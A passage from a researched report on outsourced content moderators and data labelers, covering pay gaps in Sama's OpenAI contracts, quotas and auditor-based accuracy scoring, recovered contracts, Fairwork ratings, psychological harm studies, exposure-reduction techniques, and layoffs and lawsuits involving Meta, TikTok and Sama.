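| Sama's labelers for OpenAI, Kenya | 21,000 shillings ($170) | About $240, plus commission | Hourly pay below a Nairobi receptionist's minimum | Perrigo |
| Sama's data labelers, Kenya, 2025 | At least 30,805 shillings ($238) | Not given | Above the minimum wage, below independent living-wage estimates | Fairwork |

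(The average comes from Pidoux and colleagues, converted at Fairwork's 2025 exchange rate.)

A living wage is what a worker needs to give a household a basic but decent life, and it is often well above the legal minimum. Teleperformance told TBIJ that its base pay in Ghana is more than double the minimum wage, but pay at that level can still be too low to live on in Accra. Sama says it follows a standard method for calculating a living wage, but Fairwork found that it leaves dependents out of the food costs, which are usually a poor household's largest expense.

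Much of the pay in Ghana also depends on targets. At the top of the range, bonuses make up about 73% of the total, and one worker there told Equidem that they made up 72% of his pay. Equidem wants to cap bonuses at 25% of total pay. With a base of 1,300 cedis, such a cap would limit total pay to about 1,730, so it would help only if the base were also much higher. To keep top pay at 4,900, the firm would have to raise the base to 3,675, nearly three times its present level.

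Platforms can afford higher wages more easily than their contractors can. TBIJ compares Meta's profit of $62 billion in a year with Teleperformance's $589 million. Teleperformance's profit comes to about $1,200 for each of its 490,000 employees, which would not fund a large raise for everyone. Meta's comes to over $4 million for each of its 15,000 or so reviewers.

### What OpenAI paid and what workers received

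The best evidence of the gap between what clients pay and what workers earn comes from the contracts under which Sama's workers in Kenya labeled disturbing text for OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. According to Perrigo, junior labelers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the quality analysts who checked their work up to $2. Workers therefore took home between 11% and 16% of the hourly rate.

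A junior labeler earned a base of $170, about $70 a month for reading explicit material, and commission for speed and accuracy. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. If that figure is before tax, labelers' pay fell short of it by less than it appears.

Sama disputed the wages, saying that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top of that range. Even $3.74 would be only 30% of the $12.50 fee. Sama also pointed out that the fee covered its buildings, benefits, analysts and team leaders. If one analyst on $2 an hour checked the work of four labelers, that would add 50 cents to the cost of each labeler's hour, leaving about $10.50 for everything else, including tax and any profit. Perrigo's documents show the gap between the fee and the wages, but not how much of it Sama kept.

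OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000. If Sama billed all of it by the hour, OpenAI bought 12,000 hours of work, and by Perrigo's figures the workers took home between $16,000 and $24,000 for it.

OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay. But because OpenAI paid by the hour, faster work made each label cheaper for it, whoever set the pace. At 250 passages per nine-hour shift, the highest figure workers gave, each labeled passage cost OpenAI 45 cents, of which a junior labeler received about 5 cents. At 70 passages, the figure Sama gave, each cost OpenAI $1.61.

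### Seconds, quotas and monitoring

Time limits vary widely. An Ethiopian moderator who reviewed Facebook posts for Sama told Hellerstein that he had 60 to 70 seconds per post. Foxglove (2025), a group that campaigns for moderators, reports that moderators in Ghana sometimes get 20 seconds per video. Moderators in Colombia and Kenya told Equidem that they had 7 to 12 seconds per case and reviewed 700 to 1,000 cases a shift.

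These limits probably don't cover all the time spent on a decision, because 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only 3 hours and 20 minutes. Álvaro, a TikTok moderator in Bogotá, had a target of 900 videos and about 15 seconds to watch each one. He worked seven hours per shift, excluding breaks, which allowed 28 seconds per video and left him about 13 seconds to choose the labels and open the next one. A Tunisian moderator told UNI that daily targets had more than doubled in a year and that people watched videos at double or triple speed to keep up.

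According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), firms use software to track tasks per hour, decision speed, error rates and idle time, then use the scores to decide bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. The article relies on a small confidential survey and a few named or pseudonymous workers. Participants in consultations for *Engineered Precarities* (2026), a report for Germany's development agency, GIZ, described checks by live video, and GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) also reports keystroke monitoring. Consultations can establish that such practices exist but not how common they are.

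Two moderators told UNI that their software let them opt out of the worst material, but that they then received few or no tasks, were counted as inactive and earned nothing for that time.

Sama now sets daily targets automatically from a team's average performance, which is meant to keep them achievable within normal hours. However, the average can rise as slower workers catch up. If five workers complete 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 tasks, the target is 100. Once the two slowest reach 100, the average is 106, and three workers are below the target. Fairwork accepted the new system as an improvement, and it may be better than having a manager invent the targets. On an older Sama project, one worker's daily target had risen from 500 tasks to 800.

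### Learning to predict the auditor

Firms also score accuracy, typically by having a more senior reviewer check a sample of decisions:

accuracy score = decisions that match the auditor's ÷ decisions checked

A moderator's accuracy score measures agreement with one auditor, or with a few. Suppose a moderator thinks a woman's post quoting a slur she heard on a bus should stay up, but expects auditors to remove such posts eight times out of ten. Removing the post is more likely to match the auditor's decision, so a moderator whose rent depends on a bonus for accuracy has good reason to remove it. The post is then labeled hate speech in the database because of a guess about the auditor, and a model trained on that label learns to reproduce the guess.

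Workers' accounts fit this reasoning, though they can't show how often it leads people to change a label. One former moderator told AlgorithmWatch that disagreeing with automated quality checks could affect her bonus. Another, from Ethiopia's Tigray region, had to judge ambiguous posts about the war there and said the difficulty lowered his team's scores and bonuses. Someone from Tigray may well understand such posts better than the auditor. Tighanimine and colleagues cite earlier research in which firms gave quality analysts' views more weight even when moderators had the relevant knowledge.

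Small samples make the pressure worse. If an auditor checks 50 decisions against a target of 95%, the moderator can have at most two mismatches. A moderator who agrees with the auditor 95% of the time in the long run, with mismatches falling at random, would still miss the target in about 46% of such checks. The moderator's safest response is to aim well above 95% by always giving the expected answer.

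This also weakens the case for collecting several labels per item, because a majority vote corrects mistakes only if the labelers make them independently. If three labelers all try to match the same auditor, their shared answer is at best about as accurate as the auditor's. The labels will look more reliable than they are, because the labelers now agree even though nobody has clarified the rule.

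A platform could fairly reply that it wants moderators to follow the auditor's reading of the rules. The rules are its own, users deserve the same treatment whichever moderator reviews their post, and new moderators have to learn the official reading from somebody. This works when the auditor is right, but it is a poor way to discover that the auditor or the rule is wrong.

### Contracts recovered under European law

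Many moderators have no copy of the contract they signed. To get copies, Tighanimine and colleagues used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them. The law can apply to workers outside Europe when their employer is established in the EU or moves their data through the EU. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama has offices in the Netherlands.

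Five former workers took part, three in Kenya who had worked for Teleperformance and two in Nigeria who had worked for Sama. Each listed the data they knew their employer had collected, asked whether the company held any, and then sent a detailed request. The process ran from November 2024 to March 2025. Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied, not the GDPR. Teleperformance's online form led to a no-reply address, and the company once sent a broken link. It also offered access to payslips through accounts that two workers could no longer open.

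Four of the five eventually received a contract or an appointment letter, and the two from Sama also received their confidentiality agreements. These four cases show the following:

- **Job title.** Teleperformance's documents described both workers as customer service staff, although both also moderated content. One said that the firm had told him at hiring that he would only translate text.
- **Tasks.** Teleperformance's contracts referred to a job description that the company did not supply. One Sama worker received a description of the work, which covered "reports of potentially abusive content" but never used the words "content moderation" or warned of traumatic material.
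- **Hours.** The contracts set a week of 45 to 48 hours at Teleperformance and 45 at Sama, with more as the business required. Sama's wording allowed for extra hours without extra pay.
- **Length.** One Teleperformance contract lasted three months. A Sama worker on one-year contracts later received an extension of a single week, then one of three months.
- **Bonuses.** Workers could earn up to 20% of their gross salary for meeting targets that the contracts did not specify.

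The confidentiality agreements cover information about employees and the company's operations, which could include hours, tasks and performance standards. They last for five years after a worker leaves, and the company can both seek damages for a breach and ask a court to stop it. One worker first received a copy that was missing the page with clauses 4 to 11.

Five people can't represent an industry, and these five are also co-authors of the study and officers of the union. The two Sama cases are also evidence about Kenya, since the pay is in Kenyan shillings and the agreements name Sama's Kenyan companies. But the documents came from the employers, who had no reason to make themselves look bad, and firms probably used similar wording for other staff. Pidoux and colleagues found similar patterns in their survey. Fifteen of 63 respondents had contracts of under three months, 14 of them at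 Sama, and seven had no contract. While 44% had agreed to work more than eight hours a day, 61% did so.

### Fairwork's two scores for Sama

Fairwork awards up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Sama invited Fairwork to assess it in early 2023. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023) describes visits to three Sama centers in Kenya and Uganda and 46 interviews, some with workers the researchers had contacted without the company's knowledge. Sama's first score was zero. The researchers had found unpaid overtime, screen monitoring, and contracts of one or three months. Managers could use these short contracts as discipline, since workers who fell behind risked not being renewed. Senior managers said they hadn't known that one-month contracts were widespread. Sama then made or promised 24 changes, and its score rose to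 5 out of 10.

Fairwork's 2025 follow-up gave Sama 3 out of 10. Sama did not allow site visits or a company-wide survey this time, so Fairwork recruited 32 workers through unions, other contacts and social media. It could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 changes. Workers still described being "benched", or waiting unpaid between contracts in case the company calls them back. Sama lost one point because its pay was below a living wage, and another because casual workers had no paid leave or health insurance.

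Fairwork used a stricter standard in 2025, so the lower score doesn't show that conditions got worse. In 2023 it gave points for some promises, and in 2025 only for changes it could verify. The first score would presumably have been lower under the later standard. Some conditions had improved. Sama had stopped using screen-monitoring software and had tied contracts to the length of projects, and during the assessment it agreed to count meetings and corrections as paid time. Both scores cover only data labeling, because Sama gave up content moderation in March 2023, just before the first visits.

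### Agreements with unions

Teleperformance is the clearest evidence that a large contractor can offer better terms. It had once taken legal action against a Colombian union, but in April 2023 it signed an agreement allowing its Colombian workers to organize, according to TBIJ's *Teleperformance signs historic agreement allowing Colombian workers to unionise* (2023). Four months earlier, it had reached a global agreement with UNI that covered 440,000 staff in 88 countries. UNI reports that moderators in Colombia have since won a collective contract, and that those in Portugal and Kenya are still putting the global agreement into practice. Telus Digital, a competitor, lists unionization among the risks to its business.

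UNI negotiated the global agreement, so it has an interest in calling the agreement a success, and it reports no wage or quota figures from before and after. In 2025, workers on Teleperformance's contract with Meta in Ghana accused Teleperformance of union-busting, low pay and punishing targets, TBIJ reported. Teleperformance replied that it gives moderators a wellbeing program as well as the higher base pay. Meta said it requires its contractors to pay moderators fairly, but a worker can't easily enforce a promise in a contract between two companies. According to Foxglove, managers in Ghana tell moderators to refer to Meta only as "the client".

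### Whether moderators know that they train software

Moderators who spoke to UNI Global Union believed that they were training AI and so had to label very precisely. UNI met none whose employer had told them what the labels were for, but it doesn't report how many it asked, so this doesn't show that no employer explains it. Kevin, the TikTok moderator, also said he had to work out for himself why he was correcting software.

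People hired to label data often don't know whom they are doing it for. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, cite an investigation that found Kenyan workers on Remotasks didn't know the platform belonged to Scale AI, which supplies data to large technology firms.

Moderators are unlikely to learn from their contracts that their work trains computing systems, since most of the recovered contracts hardly describe moderation. A moderator at Sama who found out might have broken the confidentiality agreement by telling anyone else.

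## Psychological harm and what reduces it

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a psychiatric diagnosis, is one of several terms that moderators and their doctors use for the harm the work can do. People with PTSD relive a traumatic event through unwanted memories or flashbacks, avoid reminders of it, and stay tense and easily alarmed. Under DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, seeing such events on a screen counts as exposure to trauma only if the viewing is part of a person's work. A moderator who repeatedly watches videos of killings can therefore qualify for the diagnosis.

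Secondary traumatic stress has similar symptoms but comes from exposure to other people's suffering. Vicarious trauma also changes how people see themselves and the world, so a moderator might come to believe that most people can't be trusted. Burnout is exhaustion and hopelessness after prolonged demands at work, and a moderator could burn out even from reviewing only spam.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) explains how watching material on a screen can cause psychological harm. People learn fear by watching bad things happen to others. This is useful if, for example, seeing a crash on television makes them avoid a dangerous intersection. Moderators watch such things over and over and can't avoid the next one. The 166 moderators surveyed for the paper reported an average of 13 unwanted memories of work material in two weeks. Still, most people who experience something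 traumatic never develop PTSD.

### Questionnaires and diagnoses

People rate their own symptoms on a screening questionnaire, which flags anyone whose total is above a cutoff. To make a diagnosis, a clinician interviews the person, asks which event the symptoms come from, and considers other explanations. Questionnaires are practical to give to hundreds of people, but they flag many who don't have the disorder. Suppose 10 out of 100 moderators have PTSD. A questionnaire that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 20% of the other 90 will flag 27 people, only nine of whom have PTSD.

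Gauthier and colleagues used both methods with 19 moderators in the Seattle area. Five scored above the PTSD cutoff on the questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. The questionnaire covers trauma from any part of a person's life, so some of the five may have had symptoms from, say, a car crash. With only one case in a sample of 19, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 26%.

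### What the surveys found

In *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024), Ruth Spence and other researchers at Middlesex University reported one of the first large surveys of moderators. They recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and encouraged them to share the survey. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025), Spence and DeMarco repeated much of it at a single company that moderates for the entertainment industry. Both surveys used the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of general distress over the past week that can't diagnose PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues used questionnaires for specific disorders and recruited their larger sample by email through contractors, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines.

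| Survey | Moderators | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Middlesex survey | 188, open invitation | General distress | 34.6% moderate to severe |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160, one company | General distress | 24.4% moderate to severe |
| Gauthier and colleagues, international | 166, through contractors | PTSD and depression questionnaires | 25.9% above the PTSD cutoff, 48.5% above the depression cutoff |
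| Gauthier and colleagues, Seattle | 19, emails, online posts and flyers | The same questionnaires | 26.3% and 42.1% |

Gauthier and colleagues also give a PTSD figure of 47.8% for the international sample, but it covers only the 90 people in that sample who reported a qualifying trauma.

The first Middlesex survey could have attracted people whom the job had upset. This is much less likely in the second, because about 80% of the company's 200 or so moderators responded. Thirty-nine of them had moderate or severe distress. The rate for the whole company would be just under 20% if none of the others had distress at that level, and just under 40% if all of them did. Spence and DeMarco cite a study in which 17.2% of students scored in the same range, so moderators seem to be worse off than students, though not enormously. Half of those who had moved from customer support to moderation at this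 company said their wellbeing had improved.

Interviews give a better idea of what such scores mean in practice. In *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023), moderators who had viewed child sexual abuse material described anger, anxiety and intrusive thoughts. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a case, from a hospital in Barcelona, of PTSD linked to the work. Such accounts can show that moderation harms some people and how, but not how many people it harms.

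### Whether the work is the cause

None of these researchers measured moderators' health before they took the job. Their results could overstate the harm if people with earlier trauma or depression are more likely to become moderators, perhaps because they have fewer alternatives. The results could also understate it, because the moderators harmed most may quit before anyone surveys them.

A comparison group helps with the first problem. In Seattle, Gauthier and colleagues compared the 19 moderators with 26 data labelers and technical support workers who had similar pay, hours and education but didn't expect to see distressing material. On the PTSD questionnaire, 15.4% of the comparison group also scored above the cutoff, and the two groups did not clearly differ.

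The interviews seem to show a much larger gap. Researchers often express such gaps as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = difference between two group averages ÷ typical spread of individual scores

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For interviewer-rated PTSD severity, *d* was 1.50. But interviewers rated these symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had one because of their work. Only one of the 26 people in the comparison group did, and that person scored 1. The group's reported average was 0.04, which is 1 divided by 26, so the other 25 must have counted as zero. The method therefore produced much of the gap between the groups. The moderators' average was also low, at under 6 on an 80-point scale.

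The depression results are more worrying. Three moderators had a current mood disorder and nobody in the comparison group did, although the groups no longer differed three months later. Eleven of the 19 moderators had suffered major depression at some point, compared with seven of the 26 people in the comparison group, but some of the moderators' episodes could have happened before they took the job. Hazardous drinking was more common in the comparison group.

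If the material itself does harm, people who see more of it should be worse off. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who reported seeing something distressing every day scored 4.7 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who reported it less than monthly, a difference of about two-thirds of the typical spread in scores. However, people who are already distressed may report more exposure because they find more of what they see distressing.

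In the first Middlesex survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about how the work helped users, and guilt about taking breaks. They concluded that a good working environment can protect people. This is plausible, but feeling unsupported or guilty could also be a symptom of distress. In Gauthier and colleagues' samples, daily hours of exposure to distressing content did not predict PTSD or depression. Most of those moderators spent four hours or less a day on such content, so the finding is weak evidence about people who do it all day.

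Content moderation very probably makes some moderators ill, and working conditions probably affect how many. The surveys can't show how much of the distress would disappear if the same people had other jobs.

### The medical reports from Nairobi

In December 2024 the Guardian reported that Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. The diagnoses were part of a lawsuit against Meta and Sama. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that former Sama moderators still say the job left them with lasting psychological harm.

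A psychiatrist's diagnosis is better evidence than a questionnaire score that a particular person is ill. The reports are much weaker evidence about moderators in general, because people who felt well had little reason to sue. Suppose a firm had employed 1,000 moderators, 200 of them sued, and 140 of those had PTSD. The rate would be 70% among those who sued, but could be as low as 14% among all the firm's moderators if nobody else had PTSD.

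Litigation also makes the cause harder to establish. People seeking compensation have a reason to emphasize their symptoms, though a clinician can check for inconsistencies, and Meta has an equally strong reason to dispute them. The moderators had also lost their jobs, and some came from places with recent wars, such as Tigray. Either could have contributed to their illness. Earlier trauma wouldn't clear an employer, however, because videos of war may be especially harmful to people who have lived through one. Independently examining former moderators who didn't sue, along with Sama staff who did other work, would show much more about the cause.

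### Whether training software adds harm

Labeling data to train a model can expose people to more disturbing material than live review does. In a hypothetical live queue of 1,000 items, where 5% are graphic and one person reviews each item, reviewers see graphic material 50 times. In a training set of 1,000 items, where 40% are graphic and three people label each item, labelers see it 1,200 times. The 40% is about the share of undesired text in OpenAI's active learning. If the resulting model later spares moderators 10,000 such viewings, total exposure falls, but the labelers may not be the people who benefit.

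Labeling content to train a system can also require workers to look at it more closely. In *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) designed an experiment in which workers would record an image's category, whether it looked real or synthetic, and the reasons for their answers, partly because this could help train detection systems. Kevin, the TikTok moderator, already had to describe fights in similar detail. Guides for people who handle graphic images suggest looking at details such as clothing instead of faces, but labelers can hardly do that when they have to answer questions about an injury.

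Labelers may also miss out on hearing how their work helps people, which was associated with lower distress among moderators in the first Middlesex survey. A moderator on a live platform at least gets the video taken down, but someone labeling an old video for an unexplained project may never learn of any benefit.

These are good reasons to expect extra harm, but direct evidence seems to be missing. The data labelers in the Seattle comparison group can't provide it, because the researchers chose people who didn't expect distressing material. A useful study would compare live moderators with people who label equally graphic videos for training, and record how often each person watched such videos.

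Engineers can reduce people's exposure to disturbing images by having software do most of the labeling. *Leveraging Large-Scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to collect more examples of such images. An existing model searched a large photo collection for likely ones, and a person labeled 1,000 disturbing and 1,000 harmless images. Software then gave other images the same label as the hand-labeled ones they closely resembled. It labeled 92.5% of the images, so people had to label no more than 7.5%. Accuracy on a standard test was 1.94% better than the previous best, so in this case reducing exposure didn't make the model worse. However, images that resembled none of the hand-labeled ones got no label, and those might be the most useful for training.

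### Filters and mental techniques

Meta lets its moderators blur images or turn them gray. *No evidence of protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments suggesting that this doesn't reduce harm. In one, 309 volunteers were randomly assigned to judge blurred, gray or unaltered versions of 32 images, most of them disturbing. Anxiety rose and mood worsened by about the same amount in all three groups. Volunteers who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which may have canceled out any benefit.

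The filters reduced accuracy only slightly. On average, each group recognized between 13.4 and 13.6 of the 14 clearest violations. But the researchers had made sure people could still identify the blurred images, and a moderator trying to tell a real injury from stage makeup might do worse. When another 365 volunteers could choose a version, 70% chose the unaltered images, about half of them because they wanted to be accurate. Those who chose a filter had about as many intrusive memories as the rest (*d* = −0.03) and found them somewhat more distressing (*d* = 0.31), perhaps because more sensitive people chose filters.

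Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan got a slightly better result with working moderators, who viewed unaltered images for two weeks and used a filter for the next two. Gray images increased positive feelings but didn't reduce negative ones. Blurring reduced positive feelings, and moderators found it frustrating. The moderators all knew when the filter was on, so their expectations could explain some of the change.

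Letting people control the blur looks more promising. In an experiment by Das, Dang and Lease, participants who could adjust it with a slider had more positive feelings afterward than those who saw unblurred images, while those who saw a fixed blur did not. But if adjusting the slider takes two seconds per image, a moderator who reviews 1,000 images a day loses 33 minutes and could miss a quota.

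McDonough and colleagues tested whether it helps to imagine bulletproof glass in front of the screen, a technique that some guides recommend to journalists. They randomly assigned 202 volunteers to moderate images with or without the technique. While reading an unrelated article for five minutes afterward, the volunteers who had imagined the glass had 9.4 intrusive memories on average, and the others had 9.9 (*d* = 0.03). The technique apparently doesn't help. In another experiment, pictures of baby animals during breaks increased stress among experienced moderators.

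Most of these participants were online volunteers who saw a few dozen images once. Their results cast doubt on whether a filter reduces the immediate shock, but the long-term effects on someone who sees such images every day could be different.

### Training, counseling and limits on exposure

The outsourcing firm TaskUs gives its moderators resilience training, with exercises for calming themselves and coping with stress. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 of them in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*. By the moderators' second year, secondary traumatic stress had not clearly changed (*d* = 0.10), burnout had risen slightly (*d* = 0.20), and satisfaction from helping others had fallen slightly (*d* = −0.26). The researchers, all TaskUs employees, think the lack of a clear change in traumatic stress is a sign that the training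 may protect people.

This is weak evidence, because no comparable group went without the training. Moderators had also worked there for two months on average before the first survey, so it would have missed any harm from the first weeks. Only 131 people took part at all three stages. The other 180 started with secondary stress scores about 1.6 points higher, so those who stayed in the study were probably doing better from the beginning. Savio and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to withhold the training from a control group. But TaskUs could randomly choose some new moderators to start the training a few months before the others, and everyone would still receive it. *Secondary distress in violence researchers* describes a randomized trial of group debriefings in a similar field.

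Evidence on counseling comes from surveys. In *Content moderator coping strategies*, talking to colleagues was linked to lower distress and trauma, but using wellbeing services was not. Spence and DeMarco found that people who used the services had slightly lower secondary trauma, but no clear difference in general distress. Service use accounted for about 3% of the variation in trauma scores. Counseling could be more effective than these results suggest, since the people who seek it may have been worse off already. Confidentiality might matter more. Almost a third of the moderators had at least some concern about it, and this concern accounted for about 16% of the variation in distress. A firm could address it by using counselors who don't report to managers, which wouldn't make moderation slower or less accurate.

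Counseling and training both take moderators away from reviewing content. TaskUs pays for the time, and attendance was 80–90%, but Savio and colleagues don't report how many fewer items moderators reviewed as a result.

Limits on exposure, such as YouTube's four-hour rule, make sense if harm depends on how much graphic material a moderator sees. No one appears to have tested them by giving otherwise similar moderators different limits. They also spread the material among more people. If a platform has 1,400 hours of graphic review a day, 200 people can do it at seven hours each, but a four-hour limit requires 350. Each person then sees 43% less, but 150 more people are exposed. The platform doesn't have to lose much speed if all 350 spend their other three hours reviewing spam.

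Letting moderators refuse certain queues would spare them the material that upsets them most. But some moderators told UNI that after opting out they got few or no tasks and lost pay. A fair test would have to guarantee their income and track who reviewed the refused videos, because the harm could simply shift to other moderators.

### Whether automation has reduced exposure

Spence and DeMarco doubted that AI filtering would help much, since people still had to review what it flagged. Their objection is out of date for the largest platforms, where software now makes most removal decisions by itself. TikTok's reported 76% drop in the most graphic material reaching moderators is the best evidence that total exposure has fallen, at least at one company.

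It is much less clear whether the typical moderator is better off, since the cases automation leaves are often the hardest. Finding out would require knowing how many graphic items each moderator sees and how long they spend on them, before and after automation. TikTok's figure includes neither. The health studies don't answer the question either, because Gauthier and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2024, well before Meta's switch in 2026.

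Even a large drop in exposure might not improve health to the same degree. In Seattle, people who reported more stress in their lives were more depressed three months later, and fear of losing a job is stressful. Layoffs also remove the colleagues whose support seems to help.

Automation has also created new work of this kind. Companies hire red-teamers to provoke AI models into producing harmful material so that developers can fix the weaknesses. As *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out, red-teamers have to think up ways to get disturbing output, then document what they saw and how harmful it could be. Because they try to elicit this material themselves, they may find it harder than moderators do to think of it as someone else's doing.

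## Job losses, lawsuits and proposals to share the gains

In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. The company points out that software already does nearly all of its moderation. Elton reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. That still leaves up to 5.6 million videos removed by other means in three months, and moderators also review videos that they decide to keep up.

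TikTok announced the London job cuts shortly before staff there were due to vote on whether a union should represent them. In December 2025 some of the workers who had lost their jobs began legal action, arguing that TikTok was punishing them for organizing. TikTok rejects the claim and says it was reorganizing its safety work worldwide. Its cuts in other cities support that explanation, but the vote could still have influenced the timing or the choice of London.

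About 150 TikTok trust and safety workers in Berlin faced similar plans, and some went on strike in July 2025. Their union, ver.di, said the company meant to replace them with AI and contractors. The union asked for severance pay and longer notice, which suggests that it didn't expect to save most of the jobs.

In March 2025, TikTok planned about 300 job cuts in Dublin, its European center for safety work. In July 2026 it told staff there that it might cut about 300 more by restructuring its data and AI operations team and merging quality assurance into other regional offices, according to InternetUA's *TikTok планує скоротити 300 працівників у європейському центрі в Дубліні* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The second figure is net, because TikTok was also creating 320 new posts, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026),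 so roughly 620 existing jobs must have been going. Departing workers were to get a lump sum that included a month's pay for every year of service. Weeks later TikTok told its Dublin staff it was planning further layoffs, The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026) reports.

The largest of these European cuts was at Telus, a Canadian contractor that had moderated for Meta in Barcelona since 2018. It laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after Meta ended the contract. The main unions agreed to the terms, but a smaller one, FIST, sued Telus and Meta to have the layoffs canceled. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), FIST says that more than half of the workers had already started legal action over pay, which varied with the language they worked in, and that the layoffs were retaliation. The companies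 say they acted for economic reasons. Workers who hadn't sued also lost their jobs, so retaliation is harder to prove unless the pay claims influenced Meta's decision to end the contract. The court heard the case in September 2026 and gave no date for a ruling.

### Replaced by software or moved elsewhere

An office can lose all its moderators even if software takes over only part of their work. Suppose a platform closes an office of 400 moderators. Software takes over 60% of the items, replacing 240 jobs, and the other 160 jobs move to a country where labor is cheaper. If a moderator costs $40,000 a year in the first country and $10,000 in the second, the platform saves $9.6 million a year from software, before paying for the software, and $4.8 million from cheaper labor.

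Moderators who trained the software have an argument for a share of the $9.6 million. The $4.8 million comes from a difference in wages and does not depend on stored labels.

The real layoffs are hard to divide this way because the companies don't publish how many items people reviewed before and after, or where those people were. The London cuts appear to combine AI and relocation, since TikTok cited AI but also planned to relocate work. The Dublin cuts probably do too, given the plan to merge quality assurance into other offices. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes the cuts in Ireland and Spain as a combination of the two. For Barcelona, FIST noted that Telus still provides services elsewhere in Europe, which is consistent with relocation but doesn't show that the same work moved there.

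Some moderators lose their jobs when their work moves to another contractor, rather than to software or a cheaper country. In 2023, Sama stopped moderating for Meta in Nairobi, and Majorel, another outsourcing firm, took over the work in the same city.

### Sama's 1,108 redundancies

On April 16, 2026, Sama gave notice to 1,108 employees in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract. Sama had tried to keep the work and said the layoffs complied with Kenya's Employment Act, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) reports that the employees had only six days' notice.

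The 1,108 jobs were mostly in data labeling, not content moderation. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* describes the contract as data annotation for AI systems, including the one in Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. Sama had stopped doing content moderation three years earlier, and no one has shown that AI caused the layoffs.

Meta and the workers' supporters disagree about why Meta ended its contract with Sama. In February 2026, workers told two Swedish newspapers that they were labeling footage of people having sex, using the toilet and handling bank details. Meta ended the contract less than two months after the newspapers published this. It said that Sama did not meet its standards, which Sama rejects, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*. The timing makes it plausible that the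 publicity led Meta to leave, but the dates alone don't show whether it did so by revealing a real failure to protect private footage or by embarrassing Meta.

The glasses contract is a purer example of data labor than moderation, because the labels were meant only to train Meta's systems to interpret what the glasses record.

### Who answers for the work

A moderator who sues a foreign platform has to persuade the court that it has the power to hear the case (jurisdiction) and that the platform is liable even though an outsourcing firm signed the employment contract.

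Platforms say they are customers of their contractors. Meta's lawyer in Barcelona called its relationship with the contractor "purely commercial". A shop that hires a cleaning firm doesn't usually employ the cleaners, and if it had to pay their wages when the firm failed to, it would pay twice for the same work. Making every client an employer would also remove much of the reason to hire a specialist.

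Moderators reply that a platform controls their work far more than the shop controls the cleaners' work. The platform writes the rules, decides which posts go to human moderators, and can end most of the jobs by canceling one contract. An outsourcing firm can pay for counseling, but it can't assign the beheading videos to software instead. This is a strong argument for holding platforms responsible for harm from the material itself. It is weaker for matters that the outsourcing firm controls, such as one-month contracts, unless the platform knew about them or paid the firm too little to offer anything better.

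How much the moderators collect also depends on whether the defendant can pay. In one of the Kenyan cases, the claims for forced labor, mental distress and discrimination come to 80 million shillings per person, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. That is about $620,000, or 111 years' pay at the 60,000 shillings a month that some Sama moderators earned. If 187 people won that much, the total would be about $116 million. Meta earns this in less than a day, but it could bankrupt an outsourcing firm, and the moderators would then get only part of the award.

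### The Kenyan cases

Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022. According to Mersie (2022), the suit asked for compensation, protection for unions, an independent human rights audit of the office, and the same pay scale and healthcare as Meta's own employees. Meeting the pay demand would remove one of the main reasons to outsource. Meta replied that it audits its partners and requires them to provide industry-leading pay and support. Sama had already denied paying unfairly.

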